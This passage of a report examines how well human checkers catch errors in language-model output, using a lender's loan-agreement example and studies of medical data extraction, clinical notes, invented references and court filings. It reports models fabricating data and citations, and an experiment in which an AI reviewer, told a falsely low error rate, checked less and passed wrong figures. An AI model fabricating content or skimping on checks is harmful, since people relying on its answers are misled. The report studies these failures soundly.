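| Single value | Maturity date | The clause, the text around it and any amendments, with the full agreement one click away |
| List | Guarantors | The full agreement and related deeds, open at the list of parties |
| Summary or conditional right | Whether the borrower can extend | The full agreement, open at the relevant clause, with its definitions within reach |
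| Statement that something is absent | No interest rate for late payment | The full agreement with a search tool |
| Disputed answer | Whether a guarantee covers interest | The full agreement first, then a critique or arguments for both sides |

The lender can test two displays by planting the same errors in both and comparing catch rates. If the judgements are independent, about 30 planted errors per display would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between CSIRO's full-document and explanation groups. Detecting the 7-point gap between passages and the full document would take about 550 per display.

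## What error rates remain after checking in real work

To measure the residual error rate without planted errors, researchers have to establish the right answers another way, usually by having a second team extract the same facts. In the best study of this kind, which used medical research papers, 9.0% of the answers were still wrong after a person had checked them, about seven times the 1.25% in the running example.

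### Model extraction in six medical reviews

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and extracts the same details from each, such as the number of participants and the size of an effect. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two methods of extracting these data in six ongoing reviews. In one method, a person extracted the data and a second person checked them, while in the other, the model Claude extracted the data and a person checked them. Both methods covered the same 9,341 data elements from 63 studies.

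The breakdown by error type and the times below come from a talk by the study's lead author, Gartlehner (2025), *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*.

| | Model, then a checker | Person, then a checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect elements (95% interval) | 9.0% (8.4–9.6%) | 11.0% (10.4–11.7%) |
| Major errors (95% interval) | 2.5% (2.2–2.8%) | 2.7% (2.4–3.1%) |
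| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Misallocated data | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Incorrect calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The model and checker made fewer errors overall, but the two methods were about equal on major errors, meaning those that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrected them. Missed data made up about 60% of the errors with both methods, even though a second person had looked at every extraction. At the same rates, a lender with 10,000 checked answers would still have 900 wrong ones, 250 of them with major errors.

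The abstract also gives a positive predictive value, normally the share of extracted values that are right, of 99.2% for the model and checker and 98.9% for the two people. These figures seem too high, since 3.3% of the elements on the model's side contained misallocated, miscalculated or fabricated data. The arithmetic works only if fabricated values alone were counted as errors. The two percentages may also be swapped, because the preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, gives 98.9% for the model and checker, which fits their higher rate of fabrication. Based on the published rates, about 95% of the values the model and checker filled in seem to have been right.

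In the human-only method, one person extracted the data and a second checked it. This is less strict than the standard Cochrane sets for medical reviews, which requires two people to extract outcome data independently. According to Gartlehner's slides, earlier studies found error rates of 34–36% for one person working alone, 16–24% when a second person checked the work and 14–16% for independent extraction by two people. In the new study, the model replaced one of the two people in the checked method. Error rates with and without the model were lower than all of these ranges, probably as much because of how each study counted errors as because of how well people worked.

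The intervals in the table are too narrow. They match what the usual formula gives if all 9,341 elements are independent, but elements from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together. The error rate can also vary a lot between reviews. In preliminary results for two of the reviews, from an earlier talk by Gartlehner (2024) with the same title, the model and checker got 5.5% of elements wrong in a review of ways to put mental health programmes into practice and 13.6% in one on support for bereaved people. There were about 148 elements per paper, so if the correlation between elements in the same paper were 0.1, as in the earlier example of auditing a graph, the 9,341 elements would carry about as much information as 600 independent ones. The 9.0% would then be uncertain by about 2.3 points either way. The gap between the two methods is less uncertain, because both teams worked on the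 same papers, but it is only two points.

The median saving was 41 minutes per study, though Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently. But in a review of nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery, the model and checker took longer than the two people, with a median of 85 minutes compared with 60.

The models were Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2023 and 2024. Current models should make fewer mistakes on the same papers, but checkers may catch a smaller share of them, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

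A pilot on easy documents can give far too low an error rate. Before the main study, Gartlehner's team had Claude extract 160 elements from ten published drug trials, and it got 6 wrong (3.8%) with no human check. Drug trials usually report their results clearly, but the six reviews in the main study also included studies that had not assigned treatments at random. A lender that tests its system on ten standard-form agreements could also get too low an error rate.

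### How the researchers established the right answers

Gartlehner's 2024 talk describes how the team judged the two extractions. A first adjudicator, who did not know which method had produced which extraction, decided whether the two agreed in substance. If they differed, the adjudicator checked the original article, decided which was wrong and rated how serious the error was. A second adjudicator reviewed all the disagreements, and a third settled any differences between the first two. The human-only extraction was the initial reference standard, and the adjudicators corrected it where they found it wrong.

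In the small test on ten drug trials, Claude's output exposed 21 minor errors in the data that people had extracted, such as a standard deviation of 1.1 that should have been 11.1. If the researchers hadn't corrected these errors, they would have counted the model's right answers as wrong in these cases.

Sometimes the two sides disagreed but neither was wrong. For example, one team took results for everyone assigned to a treatment, while the other took results only for patients who had followed the trial's plan, and the instructions did not make clear which to use. The two methods disagreed on 22.8% of the elements, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%. If every error that the team counted involved a disagreement, at least 2.8% of the elements, or about one disagreement in eight, had no error on either side. A lender can expect similar disputes wherever a question can be read in two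 ways.

The adjudicators opened the articles only for disagreements. If both teams gave the same wrong value, the element counted as correct for both, so the published error rates are minimums:

true error rate = measured error rate + share of elements where both sides made the same error

The last term is the same for both methods, so it does not change the difference between their error rates. However, the 9.0% is too low if any of the elements on which the teams agreed were wrong. If 3% of them were wrong, both error rates would rise by 2.3 points, to 11.3% and 13.3%, because the teams agreed on 77.2% of all elements.

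Omissions, the most common kind of error in the study, are also the kind that its method is most likely to undercount in this way, because two blanks always match, while two people who misread a number will often write down different wrong values. If the teams' omissions were independent, both would have missed the same item in only about 0.4% of cases (5.5% × 6.5%). They probably weren't independent, because a figure that one team overlooks in a footnote or supplementary file is hard for the other team to find too.

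As with the reference graph, checking a random sample of the agreements would fill most of this gap, provided the sample included the blanks. If someone checked 300 of them and found no errors, the upper end of the Wilson interval would be about 1.3%, so shared errors would add at most about one percentage point to the overall rate.

It would also be useful to know what share of the model's errors the checkers caught, but neither the abstract nor the slides give an error rate for Claude's output before the check. The earlier formula shows what different starting points would imply, if the checkers introduced no errors of their own:

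| Wrong before checking | Wrong after checking | Implied catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 9% | 25% |
| 15% | 9% | 40% |
| 20% | 9% | 55% |
| 36% | 9% | 75% |

Claude would have had to get more than a third of the elements wrong for the catch rate to match the 75% in the running example. That is possible on difficult papers, but a lower catch rate seems more likely because so many of the remaining errors were omissions.

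### A planned test of a 2026 model

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for a similar study with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model. The researchers plan to use 100 randomised trials of treatments for children in Canada, with 44 independent data elements from each, or 4,400 in all. In one team, one person will extract the data and another will check them. In the other, one person will prompt Claude to extract the data and another will check them. A search in December 2026 found the protocol but no results.

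The new study will also miss cases where both teams make the same error, because under its protocol the adjudicator will not check elements on which the teams agree. It will have one adjudicator instead of three, so nobody will catch that person's mistakes.

The protocol's wording suggests that the researchers will calculate accuracy from the disagreements alone, so readers will need to check the denominator when the results appear. By that measure, the model and checker in the Gartlehner study would have scored about 61% instead of 91%, because their errors made up 9.0 of the 22.8 percentage points of disagreement. The new study will also count a chain of connected errors once. If a team picks the wrong primary outcome, for example, the wrong date for measuring that outcome will not count as a second error. This is a sensible way to avoid exaggerating the number of mistakes, but someone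 still has to correct both entries.

Two smaller experiments in the plan could be useful to a lender. In one, the researchers will give Claude the same 25 trials again after a week and after a month to see whether its answers change. In the other, they will ask it to check its own extractions for errors and, if it misses some, tell it which elements are wrong. Comparing the two steps should show whether the model fails to detect its errors or can't correct them.

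### Drafts of medical notes

Doctors increasingly edit notes that a model drafted, which is close to checking an answer on a screen. Clinical researchers call a fabricated statement in such a note a confabulation.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated records system. An hour later, they edited a model's drafts for the same cases. The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one confabulation and six omissions. The confabulation described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced one left it in.

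Five out of six is 83%, but the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 97%, and the result covers only how doctors handle this particular error. The conditions also made the error easier to catch, because each physician had written their own note about the patient an hour before seeing the draft, much as in blind extraction, and so had good reason to be surprised by a splint. A doctor who starts from the draft might not be surprised by it.

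Song and colleagues compared the six omissions with the notes the physicians had written by hand. In 21 of 36 cases (58%), the physician had left out the same item. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing items were not very important, and they may be right. Such shared omissions would also be a problem for any study that treats agreement with a human note as proof that a draft is complete.

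Editing did not clearly make the drafts more accurate. Three other physicians, who did not know how each note was written, gave the untouched drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, the edited versions 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. The drop after editing was statistically significant in the main analysis but disappeared when the researchers used only each rater's first look at a case. The raters also agreed poorly about correctness. The clearest benefit of editing was more concise notes.

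Less time with the record may lead to worse results. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) examined summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. For each patient, a junior doctor spent ten minutes reading the record, then had three minutes to improve each of two summaries, one by the patient's own physicians and one by a model. The doctor did not know which was which. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions, giving 200 ratings in all.

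| Which edited summary had fewer confabulations? | Ratings |
| --- | --- |
| The physicians' | 52 |
| The model's | 19 |
| No difference | 129 |

Of the 52 ratings that favoured the physicians' version, 43 favoured it slightly. The raters attributed many of the model's confabulations to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. They also found the model's summaries considerably more complete, and overall quality was about even.

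Small and colleagues suggest that model drafts may lead hurried doctors to make more errors. A simpler explanation is that the drafts started with more confabulations and three minutes was not enough to remove them. The study can't show which explanation is right because nobody counted the confabulations before editing. The system used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither model could take in the whole record, so the system worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround. The hospital has since worked with its software supplier to add citations that link each fact in a draft to the original note.

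### The fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, cites a much more encouraging result, in which human review cut the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The result comes from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) and concerns dictation software from 2016, well before doctors used language models to write notes.

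Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that doctors dictated at two American health organisations. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared all three versions with it.

| Version of the note | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
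| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor signed | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists cut the number of errors by 91%, and the doctors then cut the remainder by about half. Transcriptionists normally edit while listening to the recording, so they compare the whole text with its source. The doctors had the harder job of finding the few errors the transcriptionists had missed, and probably relied on memory for much of it. The fall from 63.6% to 7.8% therefore reflects both rounds of checking, and most of it came before the doctor saw the note.

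Speech recognition errors are also easier to notice than a language model's. In one case, the software transcribed "serial" examinations as "cereal" examinations. A language model rarely produces nonsense like that, and a false statement that the patient received a splint reads perfectly well. But some of the dictation errors were just as hard to notice. One doctor prescribed the painkiller oxycodone every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. A similar error for the lender would be an answer that leaves out "if the lender agrees".

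The researchers also missed errors. In a subset of 33 notes, two annotators found 329 errors between them, but only 171 were found by both. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary words. Some errors were probably missed by both, so the counts in the table may be slightly low.

### Invented references in scientific papers

An organisation can also look for errors in finished work, after all the expected checks are done. Scientific references suit this approach because a cited paper either exists or does not. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

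Zhao and colleagues used software to search for each reference's title in large publication databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search because of a misspelling or an obscure source, so the researchers measured the failure rate before language models came into wide use and counted only the later increase. By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimate that papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 hallucinated references.

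The estimate is given to six digits but is less exact than that, because it extends data from August to December. It's also likely to be low, because it counts only references whose titles don't exist and misses real papers that don't support the claims attached to them. For the lender, the equivalent would be catching citations of a clause 7.9 that isn't in the agreement but missing citations of clause 7.1 for something it doesn't provide.

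These errors got past the papers' authors, but they don't show what share of invented references authors catch. Calculating that share would require knowing how many invented references the models produced. The 147,000 that remain are consistent with authors having removed 10% of about 163,000 or 90% of nearly 1.5 million. Nor does anyone know how many authors checked at all, and errors that nobody looked for can't be used to measure how well people check.

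Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who screen papers before they appear. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. However, arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists. They remove some invented references only because they reject whole papers, often for other faults. The journal figure is closer to a test of checking, but editors and reviewers may not have looked up the references either.

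Most of the increase came from papers in which only a small share of the references could not be found in the search. If exactly one of a paper's fifty references is invented, a reader who checks five at random will miss it 90% of the time.

### Court filings with invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of that year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, but more than five weeks of it remained and there were probably some earlier decisions he had not yet found.

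With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database includes only cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out hallucinations that people removed before filing and those that nobody noticed. There is also no count of all the filings that people prepared with a model, so the 2,334 cases cannot be turned into an error rate.

They are even less informative about professional checkers. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, and many of these people had no lawyer to check the work.

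Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Some of the decline may instead come from a change in the kind of error. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February decision in which the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. An opponent can expose an invented case with one search, but has to read a real decision to discover that it does not contain the quoted words. Courts may be catching a smaller share of these errors, so the number caught could fall faster than the number made.

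### How often people say they check

Many people who use AI at work say they don't check its output, which leaves any errors in place. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes a survey, run with the accounting firm KPMG, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), 66% of the employees in that survey relied on AI output without verifying it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on AI too much. The same paper cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI output.

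These figures depend on what people counted as relying and verifying. An employee who once sent an unchecked email might belong to the 66% and still check every figure in a contract. In a smaller survey by Ryser and colleagues, of 192 people mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about 11% described this habit, saying they adjusted their trust to the situation, such as whether they were making an important decision. Among those who used language models, 82% had heard of hallucinations and 68% had come across one, but 49% said such experiences had not changed how much they trusted the models.

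Someone whose job is to check answers presumably does so more often than an ordinary office worker. The lender can get evidence of this by having its software log whether the checker opened the agreement before accepting an answer. Opening a document doesn't prove that anyone read the right clause. But if a checker accepts "no guarantor" for Loan 12 without opening the agreement, the lender knows that nobody has checked that answer, even if it is recorded as checked.

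## What it costs to check every answer

The hours needed for a full check grow in proportion to the number of documents:

total time = documents × (time to open and learn the document + answers per document × time per answer) + flags × adjudication time per flag

In the running example, checking 10,000 answers at 45 seconds each takes 125 hours. CSIRO's full-document group took a similar 45.8 seconds per judgement, but its documents were news articles. For illustration, suppose a checker also needs five minutes to open a loan agreement, find any amendments and see how it is organised, and an adjudicator spends three minutes on each of the 1,325 flags.

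| Contracts | Checking answers (hours) | Opening contracts (hours) | Adjudicating flags (hours) | Total (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 125 | 42 | 66 | 233 |
| 5,000 | 1,250 | 417 | 663 | 2,330 |
| 50,000 | 12,500 | 4,167 | 6,625 | 23,292 |

The largest job would occupy about 15 people for a year, at 1,600 working hours each. The model costs little by comparison. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a study of breast cancer records, the model's fee was about $260 for 1,734 patients, or 15 cents each. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* that the expert's time is the main recurring cost once such a system is running.

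The total depends heavily on the time per item. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to estimate that people would need 114 hours to screen 9,132 articles at 45 seconds each. But 45 seconds is the midpoint of a range from 30 to 60, which gives 76 to 152 hours. A lender should time its own checkers on a few dozen contracts before setting a budget.

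### What makes a contract quicker or slower to check

Checkers get faster with practice, but their slow start adds little time to a large job. If they start at 60 seconds per answer and speed up steadily to 45 over the first 50 contracts, the slow start adds about two hours, whether the job has 500 contracts or 50,000.

Shared templates save time throughout the job. If 400 of the 500 contracts follow a standard form, and each of those takes one minute to open and learn instead of five, the lender saves about 27 hours. But a checker who knows the form well may not notice that the parties changed a clause.

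A checker can also use one passage to check several answers. For example, Clause 7 of Loan 12 covers the maturity date, the extension and the notice period. If this cuts the time for five of the 20 answers per contract from 45 seconds each to 15, it saves about 21 hours in total. To save that time, the lender has to group the questions by clause and give each contract to one person. If four specialists shared every contract, all four would have to open it, and the total opening time would rise from 42 hours to 167, although each specialist might be faster at their own questions.

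A tired checker might slow down, or might keep the same pace by reading less carefully and miss more errors. In the second case, the hours recorded would not reflect the effect of fatigue.

Apart from practice, these effects change the cost per contract but leave the total roughly proportional to the number of contracts.

### The time spent per error found

Most checks confirm an answer that was already right. The checking time for each error found is therefore much longer than 45 seconds:

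time per error found = time per answer ÷ (error prevalence × catch rate)

If 5% of answers contain an error and checkers catch 75% of those errors, checking takes 45 ÷ (0.05 × 0.75) = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, per error caught. The last column below adds the time to open contracts and resolve flagged answers.

| Error prevalence | Errors found in 10,000 answers | Checking time per error found | All time per error found |
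| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | 1,350 | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 5% | 375 | 20 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 1% | 75 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 hours 56 minutes |
| 0.5% | about 38 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 5 hours 49 minutes |

A more accurate model barely shortens the check, because someone still has to open every contract and look at every answer, and most of the flags are false alarms. At a 0.5% error rate, the check takes 218 hours, compared with 233 at 5%, but finds a tenth as many errors. If checkers also catch a smaller share of errors because errors are rare, each error found takes even more time.

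At 5% prevalence, the full check is worth doing if an average error would later cost more than 37 minutes of staff time. A wrong maturity date could easily cost more than that, but a misspelt street name might not.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should spend on each item. Suppose that an error, if there is one, takes κ minutes to find on average, and that the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). A missed error costs *c* minutes later, while one caught in time costs *R* minutes to repair. With prevalence *q*, the chance that an error is present and still unfound after *V* minutes is *q*e^(−*V*/κ). Another minute of checking is worth its cost as long as this chance is above κ/(*c* − *R*), so the checker should stop when:

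*q*e^(−*V*/κ) = κ/(*c* − *R*)

The left side is the residual error rate, and the right side does not contain *q*. So as long as prevalence is at least κ/(*c* − *R*), a checker who follows the rule leaves the same error rate however good the model is, and a better model only makes the work faster. Below that prevalence, checking is no longer worthwhile.

In the running example, catching 75% of errors in 45 seconds implies that κ is about 32 seconds. If a missed error wastes an hour and a repair takes three minutes, the threshold is about 0.95%. The checker should spend about 54 seconds per answer at 5% prevalence and 24 seconds at 2%, and would leave 0.95% of answers wrong in both cases. This simplified calculation ignores false alarms and the time to open contracts, requires the checker to know the prevalence, and treats every error as equally easy to find.

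### What a second or third checker adds

That last assumption matters when the lender considers paying for another check. If all 500 errors were equally hard to find and the checkers worked independently, a second person would catch 75% of the 125 that the first one missed, leaving about 31. A third person would reduce this to about 8.

Real errors differ in difficulty, and in the emissions experiment people missed most of the misapplied definitions. Suppose that each of the lender's checkers has an 80% chance of catching any of 450 easy errors and a 30% chance of catching any of 50 hard ones. The average catch rate is still 75%, but further checks now achieve less:

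| Number of checks | Missed if all errors are equally hard | Missed if 50 are hard | Hard errors among these | Checking time per additional error found, if 50 are hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 125 | 125 | 35 | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 31 | 43 | 25 | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 3 | 8 | 21 | 17 | 5 hours 45 minutes |

After three checks, about four in five of the remaining errors are hard ones. They may also be the most expensive, because an answer that misapplies a definition can misstate what the borrower owes.

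More checkers also raise more false alarms. If each checker independently flags 10% of the correct answers, one flags 950, two flag 1,805 between them and three flag 2,574. Adjudication takes 113 hours with two checkers, compared with 66 hours with one.

These figures are still optimistic, because checkers can make the same mistake when they read a source. A second check may be worthwhile if a missed error would lead to several hours of extra work. A lawyer doing a third check would probably catch more of the remaining errors than another checker with the same training as the first two.

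### What timing studies have found

The clearest measurements predate the wide use of language models. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* (Gates, Gates and colleagues, 2021) tested ExaCT, a tool that suggests sentences from a medical paper for each of 21 items, such as sample size and dose. Three experienced reviewers covered 75 papers. Each extracted the data by hand from 25, verified a colleague's extraction for another 25, and reviewed ExaCT's output for the remaining 25, so nobody worked faster because they had already read a paper.

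| Task | Median time per paper | Time per item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extract by hand | 16.4 minutes | 47 seconds |
| Verify a colleague's extraction | 8.0 minutes | 23 seconds |
| Review and correct ExaCT's output | 13.8 minutes | 39 seconds |

Reviewing the tool's answers took much longer than verifying a colleague's work, probably because only about half of the answers were fully right and the rest needed so much correction. The time per answer in the cost model therefore also depends on the error rate, especially if the checker corrects the errors too.

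The time saved depends on whose work the tool replaces. When it assisted the first reviewer, that person's time fell from 21.6 hours to 17.9, a saving of 17%. If a second person still spent 10.7 hours verifying the result, the saving on the whole job would be only 11%. When the tool replaced the first reviewer, the total fell from 32.3 hours to 17.9, a saving of 45%, but only one person looked at each paper. Gates and colleagues did not measure how accurate the corrected output was, so the 45% saving may have come with more errors.

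A randomised trial with a language model was less conclusive. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026), five reviewers in Japan completed a total of 20 forms about papers on mpox. They received a summary by OpenAI's o3 for nine of the forms, which took an average of 27.5 minutes each. The other eleven took an average of 34.5 minutes.

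The difference between those means is 7.0 minutes, or 20%, but the paper reports a saving of 7.9 minutes, or about 23%, from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between reviewers and papers. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster, so the trial does not establish that the summaries saved any time. The trial may also understate how much a model can help, because the system gave o3 only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, and reviewers had to write their own assessments and proposals for clinical action with or without a summary.

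Several other studies report larger savings, including a median of 41 minutes per study in the medical reviews by Gartlehner and colleagues. Neuse and colleagues had four clinicians fill in a database from patients' records, half of them by hand and half by correcting a model's output. Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, timed extraction from 20 health studies. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, asked 13 trial coordinators to extract details from clinical trial plans. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* covers 26 patients, and the breast cancer study covers more than 3,000.

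| Study | By hand | With a model and a human check | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babaeipour and colleagues | 150 minutes | 90 minutes | 40% |
| Neuse and colleagues | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 62% |
| Sercombe and colleagues | 36 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 63% |
| 26 patients' records | About 30 minutes | 2–3 minutes | At least 90% |
| Breast cancer records | 46 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 93% |

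The two largest savings seem to come with the lightest checks. For the 26 patients, the check took a few seconds per case. In the breast cancer study, validation took two of the project's twelve days. If the physicians spread their 96 hours evenly, validation took about 33 seconds per patient. In that time, a lender's checker could look at only one of a contract's twenty answers.

The 40% saving is in the median time, but a budget depends on the mean. Babaeipour and colleagues report that the mean fell from about 168 minutes to 121, a saving of 28%. They work for the company whose system they tested, and the coordinators reported their own times. Self-reports can be badly wrong. Lijo notes that software developers in a timed experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

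Neuse and colleagues' result is more impressive because accuracy rose from 68% to 89% as the time fell. The model helped most with facts that were hard to locate. The median time to find when a doctor first diagnosed the disease fell from 65 seconds to 13, while finding smoking history took about as long with the model as without it. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025) reports the same pattern, with the smallest time saving for facts that usually appear in a paper's abstract.

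However, the clinicians could not see values that the model had missed, so part of the time saved came from not looking for omissions. The lender's checkers will save less time if they also search the source documents for missed values.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any gain in efficiency from AI correspondingly increases the need to check its output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. On this view, lawyers must check everything because they have strict duties of honesty and accuracy, while models cannot tell whether a statement is true and do not show how they reached it. A later commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), presents this argument as a hypothesis and applies it to document review as well as research and drafting.

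In the running example, checking and adjudication together take 191 hours, or 69 seconds per answer, not counting the time to open contracts. If a person could find an answer faster than that without a model, the model would save no time. This is quite possible for simple facts, since reviewers in the ExaCT study needed 47 seconds per item by hand, including the time to read the paper. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study, gives the same condition: prompting, verifying and repairing must together take less work than they replace. One participant had stopped using models to find research papers because sifting out the invented ones took as long as an ordinary search.

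The comparison changes if the lender would also have checked a person's work. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply to Yuvaraj, argues that verification is not a new cost because lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no timings of lawyers at work. In a comment on the article, a reader replies that a real case is easy to confirm, but someone can spend a long time searching for an invented one before concluding that it does not exist.

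Both points have some merit, but the reader's point matters less for contracts because the checker has the whole document. The checker can rule out an invented clause 7.9 in seconds. Confirming that the agreement has no interest rate for late payment takes much longer, but it would take just as long if a colleague had made the claim.

Experiments with law students are evidence against Yuvaraj's paradox. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial of GPT-4 in legal analysis, found large and consistent gains in speed, and slight and uneven gains in quality. Graders did not know who had used the model. *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports a later trial in which two newer tools significantly improved the quality of students' work. But the students chose how much to verify, while Yuvaraj's argument is about lawyers who must verify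 everything.

Using a language model can save time overall even when checking takes longer. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, timed an expert who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. With their system, writing took half as long and research took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long. Total time fell by 30%, though this figure comes from one expert and six reports.

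Review time also limits how much time any model can save. In *GDPval*, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) consider experts who review a model's work and redo whatever is unsatisfactory. Lijo calculates from their figures that an expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review the model's work. Even a model that did every task instantly and perfectly could therefore make this work at most 3.7 times as fast, as long as the expert reviewed everything at the same speed.

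Using a model can also save time while making answers less accurate. Lijo proposes a break-even figure, the time saved per task divided by the number of extra errors per task. In an older experiment, consultants worked on a problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those who used GPT-4 after some training in prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those who worked without it, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The model was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245).

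The same calculation applies to the displays in the CSIRO experiment. Showing explanations instead of passages would save about 98 hours over 10,000 answers, including adjudication time. That is worthwhile only if each of the 200 extra missed errors leads, on average, to less than about 29 minutes of lost time.

Lijo also shows how misplaced trust reduces checking effort, in an experiment with an AI reviewer rather than people. The reviewer checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error, and could look up figures in company filings. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it passed no wrong figures. When they stated a rate of 3%, it looked up far fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of the briefs.

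A lender that checks every answer pays the full cost of checking, however reliable the model is. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that lawyers must either check everything or accept a significant risk until someone measures how often a tool fails on the task in hand. It cites an ethics opinion that allows less verification when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. The lender's first few hundred fully checked contracts could provide that evidence, as long as someone also estimates how many errors the checkers missed.

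## Checking a sample or the riskiest answers instead of all of them

A lender might check only some of its 10,000 answers to estimate how many are wrong, or to find the wrong ones and correct them. A random sample of a few hundred answers gives a fair estimate of the error rate, however many contracts there are. To correct all the errors, someone has to find every wrong answer.

For 95% confidence, the sample size needed for an estimate is roughly:

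sample size = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the expected error rate and *d* is the margin of error. If the lender expects 5% of answers to be wrong and wants a margin of 2 percentage points, it needs to check about 460 answers from a pool of a million, or 440 from a pool of 10,000. But a checker who reads 440 of the 10,000 answers will see only about 22 of the 500 wrong ones, so about 478 will stay in the lender's records.

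### When a sample contains no errors

If a share *p* of all answers is wrong, the chance of drawing *n* answers without a single error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, that chance is about 5%. A lender that finds no errors in 300 random answers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The rule of three gives the same bound more quickly: divide 3 by the sample size. (The upper end of the Wilson interval is a little higher, at 1.3%, because that interval splits the 5% risk of being wrong between its two ends.)

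The bound assumes that the checker notices every error. If the checker catches 75% of errors, the bound applies only to those the checker would notice, so the lender has to divide it by 0.75 to get a bound on all errors.

| Random answers checked, no errors found | Upper bound, perfect checker | Upper bound, 75% catch rate | Wrong answers that 10,000 could still contain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
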